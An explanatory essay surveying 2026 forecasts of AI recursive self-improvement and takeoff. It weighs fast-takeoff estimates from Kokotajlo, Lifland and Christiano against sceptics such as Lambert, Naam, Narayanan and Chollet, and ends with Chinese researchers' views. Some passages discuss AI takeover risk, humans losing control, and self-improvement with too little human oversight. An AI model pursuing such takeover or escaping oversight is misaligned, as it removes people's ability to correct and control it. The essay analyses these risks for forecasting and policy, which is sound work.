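Using the programmer method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over their speed without it, and that this gain was doubling every five months. An Automated Coder would make them about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months, after a correction for one unusually strong model. That difference of 1.5 months in the doubling time would make the date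 half a year earlier, November 2027.

Lifland's dates moved further in November than they had in April or August. In August, Lifland gave even odds that AI would automate coding alone before 2030. Less than three months later, Lifland expected AI to automate all of AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo's dates, already the earliest in the group, moved less. Kokotajlo had previously given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

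The group's August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. Either something unlikely happened, or the model was wrong, or the estimate of 1.7 is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model but could not reach strong conclusions. The February 2027 date depends on a small set of the same model's fastest runs, so it deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

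### Others who expect a fast takeoff

Paul Christiano's forecast attracted more attention than most because of his background. He heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI do what people intend, and previously led safety work at OpenAI and for the US government. He had also argued in a well-known essay, *Takeoff speeds*, that takeoff would be slow.

In an interview published in November 2026, Paul Christiano gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions. When Patel asked whether this meant AI taking over or disempowering humanity within 6 to 12 months, he said yes.

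*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that his main short-term worry is that AI development is becoming automated, which would rapidly increase the amount and quality of work going into AI research. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that METR's findings had influenced him, as had the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Christiano recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen, so his forecast is not OpenAI's.

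Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence may be close to the AI Futures Project's 35–65% chance of TED-AI, although his probability is lower. He meant AI much better than people at almost everything, while TED-AI only has to beat top experts. The AI Futures Project also allowed about two more months.

In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurkovic (2026) suggests a slightly later median date for superintelligence, early 2028, if nobody intervenes to slow development, and expects AI to dramatically accelerate AI research during 2027.

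Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody slowed down and nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a possibility, and he wants plans that would work whether or not it arrives that soon. He also thinks that anyone surprised by METR's assessment should have changed their mind months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same pace.

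Patel allows more time and expects superintelligence by 2030. For the past year and a half, he has argued that AI's limited ability to learn on the job holds it back at most work, and he still thinks that AI is worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics but can't replace his video editor. Patel thinks that a takeoff can begin before AI overcomes this weakness, so AI's failures in ordinary offices would be poor evidence against an early takeoff. In his view, an AI that was good only at machine learning research could make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the resulting systems would then be able to learn other jobs.

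AI companies have also named early dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. By then, OpenAI's Sam Altman had also said the company was aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In December 2025 the AI Futures Project called OpenAI and Anthropic the most bullish developers, with dates such as 2027 and 2028.

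Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but said it should be more precise and was unlikely to come true. In 2026, Anthropic was more guarded about recursive self-improvement (RSI). In the future it thought most likely, AI does most of the development work while people still set research directions and judge the results. It considered full RSI plausible and, without giving a date, warned that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

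The AI Futures Project gives these company predictions a little weight. It reasons that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the expectations of those who do must count slightly in its favour. Todd found that company leaders had recently been only a little too optimistic: events they predicted for the next six months took six to eighteen months.

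### Weak points that these forecasters admit

Outsiders can't check some of the most important evidence. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, as METR acknowledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets that the redactions include the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have to take the claim that no bottleneck is in sight more on trust than the rest of the argument. Mowshowitz suspects that the hidden evidence makes METR's case stronger.

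Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes hard to dispute only when one also considers models that Anthropic has used internally but not released.

Self-reports may exaggerate how much AI helps. In August, Kokotajlo treated a 1.04-fold speedup for programmers as a rough lower limit, based on a METR study that found speedups of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought those figures were too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's April survey of its own staff had given an average speedup of fourfold. Kokotajlo settled on twofold, but argued that staff estimates could still show how quickly the speedup is growing if people always overestimate by a similar amount. That argument fails if they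 exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive.

Lifland and colleagues also wrote the November forecast in a hurry because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. Some of the model's inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. When the group introduced the model in December 2025, Kokotajlo did not have very much trust in its estimates of when AI would reach each milestone, and had even less in its estimates of takeoff speed.

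## The cases against an imminent takeoff

Some people who doubt that a takeoff is about to begin still expect AI to speed up research a great deal, but they don't think the process will run away. Others think the idea of a takeoff is confused, or that it describes something too distant to matter for the next few years. The two groups often criticise the same forecasts, but different evidence would prove each group wrong.

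### AI speeds up research but doesn't run away

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, breaks recursive self-improvement into three assumptions: models can keep improving themselves, each improvement is bigger than the last, and the loop keeps running without losing efficiency. He agrees that models are becoming central to how companies build AI. But he expects friction to undermine all three, so that in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential curve.

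One source of friction is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. AI agents are good at improving a single number, such as how well a model predicts unseen text, but a better score doesn't always make the model more productive for users. The best researchers make many ideas work together while tracking many measures. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the challenge of post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1–3% of performance. When he was a PhD student between 2017 and 2022, there was great excitement about "AutoML", software that searched for better model designs and settings, but it never changed his job. AutoML is a weak precedent, since it could not read a paper or write a program. Lambert expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers soon.

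He also expects diminishing returns from running more agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents. Some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of similar models also tend to come up with similar solutions. Lambert illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

Here *p* is the share of a job that workers can do in parallel, and *n* is the number of workers. If agents can do 90% of a project in parallel, ten agents finish it about 5.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish it about 9.9 times as fast. More agents can never make it more than ten times as fast, because the other 10% takes the same time however many there are.

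That ceiling would rise if AI also sped up the part of the work that can't be divided among agents. Lambert thinks this part includes the intuition of the few best researchers and the time it takes to run experiments. He also thinks AI systems that manage other agents will soon have the same trouble finding enough useful work for them. The AI Futures Project expects AI's research judgement to match that of the best people in 2027. If it does, much of this friction would disappear, but AI would still have to wait for experiments to run.

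The last source of friction is resources and politics. Each company's leaders decide which projects get chips, and they also need those chips to earn money. Lambert thinks this slows progress only slightly but matters more for fears about losing control, because companies are unlikely to let AI systems run billions of dollars' worth of research computing entirely on their own.

By September, Lambert accepted in *Where I stand on RSI* (2026) that AI could soon make designing and testing experiments ten times faster, but he did not expect the same for forming hypotheses and building intuition. Much of science is communicating with colleagues and agreeing on standards, and he expected people's understanding to improve only marginally however good their tools became. He suspected that concern inside the laboratories came more from seeing thousands of agents at work than from secret breakthroughs,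 but he was highly uncertain.

Lambert would change his mind if AI made foundational breakthroughs that required imagination. He would then see recursive self-improvement as unpredictable or unstable, rather than as a tool for sustaining progress while costs rise. Impressive results from running far more agents on measurable problems would not be enough, since he considers such results fairly predictable. He also sees AI's progress in mathematics as an exception, so the hundreds of mathematical results that persuaded others in the autumn might not persuade him.

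Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, reached a similar conclusion by trying to measure the feedback loop. In September 2026, he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. If he is right, AI would not cause an explosion even if it did all the research. He still expects progress to be very rapid compared with nearly any other technology.

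*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (Naam, 2026) summarises the evidence behind this estimate. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had suggested. OpenAI's researchers also used 124 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each. At that rate, every tenfold increase in tokens would come with about 25% more experiments. Naam adds that Anthropic described more powerful AI as key to *maintaining* its pace. If research problems get harder as fast as AI gets more helpful, researchers can become far more productive without speeding up overall progress.

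Comparing tokens with experiments probably understates how useful AI is. A shortage of chips may have limited the number of experiments, and a well-chosen experiment counts the same as a wasteful one. But if the chip shortage explains why the number of experiments rose so little, that is a reason to doubt that more AI labour alone would cause an explosion.

Later evidence has weakened another of Naam's arguments. According to Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam saw no sign in September that AI progress was accelerating. Less than six weeks later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. The broader case against an imminent takeoff could still hold. Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who agree that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the last.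 *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues mathematically that the most extreme kind of runaway growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest.

In October, Naam questioned whether millions of AI agents working in parallel could make up for weak feedback. He argued that extra agents mainly add speed. They solve many problems sooner, but on harder problems the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop. Studies that predict an intelligence explosion assume far larger gains from extra agents than experiments have found.

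An apparent counterexample is OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which many people credit to a large swarm of agents. But one success isn't enough to tell how much depended on the number of agents and how much on the ability of each one.

Naam says he could be wrong and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He would revise his conclusion if better data showed a stronger self-improvement loop. Evidence that large groups of agents can make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems would undermine his argument about swarms. His predictions about newly released Anthropic data could help test that argument.

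Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a forecast that Lambert considers close to his own view. Ngo says that much of the AI safety community is now preparing for an intelligence explosion within a few years. Unless there is an extensive pause, he expects it to be "directionally correct" but "factually wrong". He predicts no superintelligence for at least eight years, until about 2034, but expects AI to advance so fast that the community will seem to have been right. He spoke up because "bandwagoning" towards an early singularity was "getting pretty wild".

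Superintelligence in 2029 would refute the date in Ngo's forecast, but it is much harder to test whether events will make the early forecasters seem right. The forecast is still a useful warning for 2030, because rapid and disruptive progress by then would fit both Ngo's view and a slightly delayed takeoff.

The philosopher Dan Williams, who sympathises with the sceptics, argues in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the best sceptical arguments show at most that RSI will be slower, superintelligence more uneven, and social change more gradual than proponents expect. He finds none of these arguments conclusive, so he thinks sceptics must allow that the early forecasts may be right.

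### How wide the middle ground is

People who expect neither an explosion in 2027 nor a long wait can still give dates many years apart. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Patel spoke with three people who build models. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, is now chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines. Beren Millidge is chief technology officer at Zyphra, which develops open-source models, and Charlie O'Neill leads model training at Baseten. Patel asked them when AI would reach three levels of ability. The table gives their answers in years from the conversation, which was published in September 2026.

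| Level of ability | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote worker that can handle general office work for a month | About 1 year for an "okay" version | About 3 years; sooner for 80–90% of the work | About 1 year if software gives it direct access to workplace tools; about 2 if it must use a browser |
| AI that makes AI researchers ten times as productive | About 2 years | Finds 2 years plausible | 5–10 years |
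| AI better than top experts at all computer-based work | 3–4 years | About 5 years in the areas laboratories focus on; perhaps longer for every field | 5–10 years |

Judging by their answers, Schulman expects AI to become better than top experts in 2029 or 2030, and O'Neill expects this between 2031 and 2036. So even Schulman would be surprised if it happened before 2028, though the AI Futures Project gives that about even odds.

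Schulman and O'Neill also disagree about which work is hard. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), reports that Schulman considers AI research relatively easy for AI because so much of it is code and mathematics. O'Neill thinks automating AI research is basically the same as building AI better than top experts, since so many of the tasks require AI to keep learning and to draw on very long stretches of information. O'Neill expects an AI office worker as soon as Schulman does, but thinks a tenfold gain for researchers will take much longer. The obstacle is O'Neill's own ability to absorb results and choose the next experiment, which is similar to Lambert's point about human understanding.

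By Greenblatt's rough formula, making researchers ten times as productive would make AI progress only about 2.7 times as fast if computing power stayed fixed. Schulman could therefore be right about the two years even if no intelligence explosion follows.

Patel also asked for the most likely technical reason superintelligence might not transform the world by 2036. Millidge suggested that AI might master everything people can turn into a test and still struggle outside the tests, but thought this unlikely. Schulman described a cycle, which could repeat more often than people expect, in which a new model amazes people and then starts to "feel dumb after a month or so". Each model catches up with people in some areas, but its poor judgement and inability to check its own work still hold research back.

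O'Neill worried that current methods might be far from the best way for a machine to learn, and that even a huge number of automated researchers built with those methods might never discover the better way. O'Neill compared AI with Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power, which looked smooth only because engineers kept making separate inventions. If today's models can't find the next invention in AI, progress could level off.

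Lambert agreed with most of what the three said about the technology but was surprised by their dates. One problem, Lambert argues, is that the milestones describe human jobs, while AI is brilliant at some parts of a job and poor at others. AI will therefore not become a "remote worker" or an "AI researcher" on any particular day.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a median date of 2040 for full automation, but still sees a 10–20% chance of a "software-only singularity" in the next three years. In this scenario, the supply of chips stays fixed, but AI uses them so much more efficiently that the field makes, say, ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, but Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify so much confidence.

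Erdil still has reason to worry about the next few years, despite his median date. A one-in-five chance of such an event within three years would be alarming, and he and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a plan for it. His predictions for 2027 are also ambitious. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store, and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

### The takeoff idea is mistaken or far off

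A deeper objection is that the idea of an intelligence explosion wrongly assumes a machine can keep increasing its intelligence by itself. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, made this case in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), before the first GPT model came out. He argued that a mind can solve problems only together with a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because human brains are suited to human lives. Most of what people can do also depends on language, books, tools and institutions that no individual could have invented.

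Chollet thought that improving the mind alone soon stops helping, because its surroundings come to limit what it can do. Civilisation as a whole does improve itself, since better tools help people make better tools. But he thought this process was far from explosive, because scientific progress had been roughly steady even as the resources going into science grew exponentially.

Chollet's argument works best against a machine that rewrites its own code in isolation. AI companies' models, by contrast, work with a large codebase, records of past experiments, thousands of chips and human colleagues. As the models improve, they also help to improve those surroundings. The argument still applies to anything that better software can't speed up, such as building chip factories. A software-only singularity would be strong evidence against Chollet's view.

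The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes a more sweeping objection, calling claims that AI is likely to become smarter than people by 2030 "completely baseless" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*). She argues that nobody can say exactly what operations a machine would need to carry out to build something smarter than people, because anyone who knew would already have done it.

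Häggström replies that this argument would rule out predicting any invention before someone knew how to make it. It also requires a kind of knowledge that AI developers have often done without. They built systems that write good programs without being able to specify the operations those systems would learn to perform. Hattiangadi is right that no one knows how to build superintelligence, but that doesn't make it unlikely.

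Eryk Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. The agents a company uses for AI research are many copies of one trained model, and Salvaggio argues that they need varied input to improve on one another's work. Without it, he expects something like microphone feedback, with the agents converging on the same tasks and ideas. Something also has to provide a signal of what counts as better and change that signal when it stops being useful. So far, people have done much of this.

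Salvaggio attributes much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics to training that rewards models for answers a computer can check. He accepts the progress is real, but says models may not be improving in the other ways that RSI would need. He cites an experiment on unpublished research questions in which AI agents kept following approaches that had clearly failed.

The comparison with a microphone is too strong, because AI research is not a closed loop. When an agent trains a small model and measures how well it works, the result is new information. The risk is also about the same whether a model improves itself or builds a better successor. Salvaggio's more serious challenge is that agents must choose good questions and recognise when to start over. He says supplying the needed variety is "not an impossible task", and if agents could do this reliably without people, much of his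 objection would no longer apply.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasters pay too much attention to what happens inside laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world while people stayed in charge. A new method has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to adopt it and change how they work. Each stage can only happen so fast, so they expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades. They rejected fast takeoff scenarios and called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

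An AI lab could in principle avoid many of these delays by using a new model in its own research, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. Slow adoption elsewhere is therefore weak evidence against a takeoff in AI research, but much stronger evidence against the economy transforming within a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) why they think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*.

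By 2026, Narayanan was discussing RSI more explicitly. In a July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, he said that the "normal technology" framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave RSI as an example of one. He took the possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it".

In September, Narayanan argued that Anthropic's graph of automation levels, whose trends Lifland and colleagues later extended, did not imply that an intelligence explosion was close. In his view, people can delegate a task to AI without automating it, automate every task without automating the whole process, and automate the process without speeding up progress. Even if progress did speed up, it need not become recursive, and recursive improvement need not lead to an explosion.

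Narayanan's main precedent is programming. A year earlier, many people had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many companies have since roughly reached that point, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan expects AI research to follow the same pattern, with AI taking over any task that people understand well enough to specify and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work between tasks.

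Narayanan also warns that productivity and progress can move in different directions. By most measures, individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed. AI could make this worse if scientists all use similar models and their ideas become more alike. METR's later assessment of Anthropic counts against this, at least at one company, but it relied largely on benchmark scores. Narayanan could reply that true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. That may be correct, but it means his claim could take years to test.

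Narayanan's prediction about Anthropic's graph could be tested sooner. He expects no sudden change as the line for "Level 4" automation approaches 100%. He doesn't expect one from Level 5 either, which he takes to mean full autonomy on individual tasks and which was still at 0% in September. If Anthropic automated all of these tasks and its progress then became several times faster, his main expectation would be wrong. He accepts that "full RSI", a closed process with too few points for human oversight, could upset the balance that keeps people in control.

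## What researchers in China and Europe expect

Most of the people on both sides of the argument so far work in the United States, and nearly all of them picture self-improvement happening inside a data centre, where AI writes code, trains a model, measures the result and tries again. Many of China's best-known AI scientists also talk about AI that improves itself, but they expect it to improve by acting in the physical world, which would take much longer.

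### A loop that runs through the physical world

Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, traces this idea through statements by company founders, academics and the heads of state-backed laboratories. It starts from a doubt about text. Books and websites contain only what people have already expressed, so an AI that learns from them alone will eventually run out of new things to learn. To go further, it needs to complete a loop:

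1. It takes in images, sound and other signals as well as language.
2. It uses a "world model", which predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action.
3. It acts through a body, such as a robot's.
4. It compares what happened with what it wanted or predicted, and the result retrains the model.

Suppose a robot is learning to carry a tray of glasses. Its world model predicts that the glasses will stay upright if it turns slowly, but one falls over. The failed prediction gives the robot information that no book contained, and its next attempt should be a little better.

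This loop is hard to speed up because a glass takes the same time to fall however intelligent the robot is. If each attempt takes a minute, one robot can make at most 1,440 attempts a day. In software, by contrast, a better AI can write faster code, which shortens the next round of improvement. The physical loop could therefore lead to very capable AI without an intelligence explosion.

Better world models could change this by letting AI practise in simulation. Many of the scientists Qian discusses think simulations can hardly match the complexity of the real world. If they are wrong, the physical loop could become almost as fast as the software one.

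The people Qian quotes hold different versions of the idea.

| Person | Position | Version of the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Peng | Chief executive of Z.ai, also known as Zhipu | Build a "brain" that understands the physical world, then give it hands and feet so that the results of its actions can retrain it |
| Wu Yongming | Chief executive of Alibaba | Through work in the physical world, AI could build its own training infrastructure and redesign its own models |
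| Zhang Bo | Professor at Tsinghua University | AI learns first from talking with people, then from acting in virtual worlds, and finally from acting in the physical world |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of Shanghai AI Laboratory | Learning through a physical presence is the last stage on the way to AGI |
| Andrew Yao | Computer scientist and Turing Award winner | AI needs a body to understand the physical world, but large models will remain the foundation |

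Wu's version comes closest to recursive self-improvement (RSI), because AI would redesign its own models and eventually surpass human intelligence. Other leading figures put less emphasis on giving AI a body. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company is betting on mathematics and code, natural language, and learning from several kinds of input. Qian found no single Chinese route to AGI, but found that people rarely presented coding as sufficient on its own.

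A year earlier, the American analysts Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) found in *Wuhan’s AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes were already exploring embodied AI, although large models still made up a significant part of the country's AI investment.

Chinese organisations are now building parts of this loop. Alibaba and Ant Group have released models for controlling robots, and local governments have paid for training centres where hundreds of robots practise real tasks. But the loop is far from complete. Alvin Wang Graylin saw more than 200 robotics firms at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. He concludes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that China has a real advantage in hardware but that software and training hold its robots back. Unitree, one of the leading makers, produced at most about 10,000 full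 humanoids in 2025 and had done only limited work on software and training.

### Chips and daily work in Chinese laboratories

Qian suspects that a shortage of chips has made the physical route more attractive. Chinese companies are badly placed if automated coding is the way to AGI, but they may have an advantage if robots and factories matter more. That is a reason to be suspicious of the theory, though it doesn't make it false.

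Lin Junyang, who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. According to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026), he added that serving customers already took up most of Chinese companies' computing power, while OpenAI and others were putting huge resources into next-generation research.

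Greenblatt's rough formula suggests that, with equally productive staff, a laboratory with a tenth of the computing power would do research about 35% as fast, and one with a hundredth about 13% as fast. These figures are only illustrative, because Greenblatt wrote the formula for changes within one company. They also leave out copying, which takes far fewer resources than discovery and helps to explain how Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones.

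A researcher in Beijing could therefore be right that no takeoff is about to begin at a Chinese company, but that would be only weak evidence about a company with ten times as many chips. At the same conference, Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie said the gap between the two countries might be widening, because American companies had many unreleased models. Speakers there put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years below 20%. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, was more hopeful. These forecasts are about which country will lead, so we can't infer from them when the speakers expected AI research to be automated.

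Lambert, who expects AI to speed up research but not to cause a runaway takeoff, visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026 and described the trip in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*. Many of the core contributors were students. Far fewer contributors than in American labs had developed opinions about the long-term social risks of AI, and they saw their job as building the best model. Everyone wanted more Nvidia chips. They used Claude heavily, even though it is nominally banned in China, so inexperience with AI coding tools can't explain any doubts they had about a takeoff.

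Their silence about long-term risks doesn't show that they dismiss those risks. Lambert at first attributed it to humility, then revised the essay to say that these researchers had grown up in a system that discourages debate about how society should change. One reader, who claimed to work at a laboratory Lambert had mentioned, replied that building superintelligence requires people mature enough to take responsibility for it. The reader complained that power and a pure engineering mindset often crowded out such thinking.

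Another member of the group asked researchers how they defined AGI, and recalled in Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) that several people at different laboratories gave the same answer: "AGI is when the AI can replace me!" Since these people build AI, they were describing something close to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). They seemed more excited than worried, and said they would happily move on to other work. They agreed that AI should be safe but thought their government should make sure of it. They were working towards what others expect to start a takeoff, but did not dwell on what might happen afterwards.

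Graylin heard a similar definition in July from Chinese laboratories, which described AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one of several long-term goals. They generally saw safety as obeying the rules, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they take human-level AI seriously but have not yet embraced the idea of artificial superintelligence.

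All these impressions come from visitors. Lambert and the writer for Interconnected were on the same tour, so their accounts are not independent. A third traveller warned in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression.

### Chinese work on self-improving software

Chinese laboratories are building systems that don't fit the impression their visitors formed. In September 2025, the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute described a "self-evolving closed loop" that records how AI agents use tools and feeds those records back into training. The institute reported that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. That number doesn't show how useful the designs were, but the loop ran entirely in software, without any robots.

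In February 2026, the Chinese AI company MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80% of its newly committed code. Anthropic reported a similar share for May. Other Chinese companies see MiniMax as purely commercial, with no ambition to build AGI. The similar shares suggest that the first stage of automation is not confined to American companies, though they don't imply equal speedups.

Neither MiniMax nor the institute used the term RSI. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, because automating coding is useful to any company, whatever it believes about AGI. Analysts who search Chinese announcements for American terms could therefore miss the same kind of work described differently.

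In March 2026, Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's models, told an audience of policymakers and investors that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Luo saw an "actionable path" to achieving it, according to *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026).

In September, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). They came from leading universities and technology companies, and their paper is titled *The Last AI Built by Humans: Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement*, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026). Someone could describe the highest level in detail and still expect it to take decades, so the plan is not a forecast.

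Z.ai's public position has developed quickly. Qian quotes an interview from shortly before the company went public, in which its chief executive described the physical loop. By November, Tang was calling RSI a critical path to AGI, as Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, and the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. These positions are compatible because a company could automate its software research first and turn to robots later. But Qian's latest evidence dates from March 2026, and the emphasis on physical experience may already describe senior Chinese scientists better than the companies.

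The shortage of chips is a reason to automate some research, such as writing kernels, the small programs that control how a chip carries out a calculation. A better kernel gets more work out of the same hardware. Researchers in Shenzhen have released a test called AscendGYM to help AI write kernels for Huawei's chips. In *Import AI 482*, Jack Clark expects it to help China pursue its own form of recursive self-improvement.

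Liu Shengyu, a kernel specialist at DeepSeek, predicted on his personal blog in September 2026 that AI would write kernels as good as his within six months to a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Irene Zhang, 2026) translates parts of the post. His forecast is one of the few from inside a Chinese laboratory to give a timeframe, and is as early as many American ones. But it covers one specialised skill, where a computer can check the work unusually well, and doesn't imply that the rest of AI research will follow on the same schedule.

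### Scientists who warn about losing control

Several of the Chinese scientists who expect AGI to take a long time have also warned that people could lose control of AI. Zhang Bo, for example, thinks intelligence requires a body and experience of the world, which suggests a slow route to AGI. Yet he has said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them. In 2022 he said he had expected this problem to arise only when machines approached human intelligence, but now thought people had "already lost control" of systems that were still rudimentary.

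Zhang Bo's concern about AI doesn't depend on a sudden rise in its abilities. Neural networks are hard to explain and can fail unexpectedly, and he thinks intelligence and control are inherently in tension, because a machine needs some freedom to behave intelligently. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* notes that he has a commercial interest in the subject, as chief scientist of a company that sells protection for AI systems.

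Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, listed recursive self-improvement in 2015 among the reasons a machine could surpass the human brain. He has continued to expect AGI around 2045, slightly earlier than the 2047 date from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. He still signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 he preferred to speed up work on defences, though he had not renounced the letter. Logogram points out that his academy has produced little safety research.

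Zhou Bowen argues that safety should advance as fast as capability. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. But Logogram finds his plan for safe AGI vague because several of its techniques are still research goals.

Some Chinese warnings use the word "consciousness" in a way that can confuse readers elsewhere. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences predicts that superintelligence would develop consciousness and that people would struggle to understand or control it. Zhang Bo has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Logogram thinks Zhang probably means stable goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan. An AI could have all of these without feeling anything, so a reader who rejects machine consciousness can still share the worry.

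In June 2026, a WIRED journalist published *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too* after attending a conference in Beijing where some sessions covered RSI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) highlighted a more immediate danger than a takeoff from WIRED's report, that competition without cooperation could lead to catastrophic cybersecurity failures. Someone could fear this while expecting AI to improve at its present pace, so WIRED's headline doesn't mean that the experts all expected a takeoff.

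Liu, by contrast, worried mainly about who would control AI. He feared that a few technology companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he particularly distrusted Anthropic. He disliked the race but felt he had to take part, since other companies would automate his work even if he stopped. He therefore expected fast progress in his own field, which alarmed him.

Political constraints make all these statements harder to interpret. Prominent scientists generally avoid contradicting the Communist Party, and some may repeat a message that officials want to spread. Liu cut short one passage of his post because he feared the censors. But Logogram argues that experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. Most of the warnings it collected were in Chinese and meant for Chinese audiences, so they were probably not meant mainly to impress foreigners.

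### Surveys, public opinion and official policy

There is very little systematic data on what Chinese researchers expect. Nobody seems to have published a large survey asking staff at Chinese laboratories when AI will automate AI research or what would happen next. The evidence is mostly interviews, speeches and visitors' impressions, and it overrepresents people who are famous or speak English.

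In interviews by Field and colleagues, participants who knew Chinese research communities described widespread doubt about an intelligence explosion. A professor from China said that people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, thought the idea impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies wanted to make money from applications. The professor, however, expected companies to try to remove people from AI research "by all means" once people became the bottleneck. These interviews add only a little evidence about Chinese opinion, because the professor was describing other people's views and seems to disagree with them. Field and colleagues themselves call the international comparison speculative.

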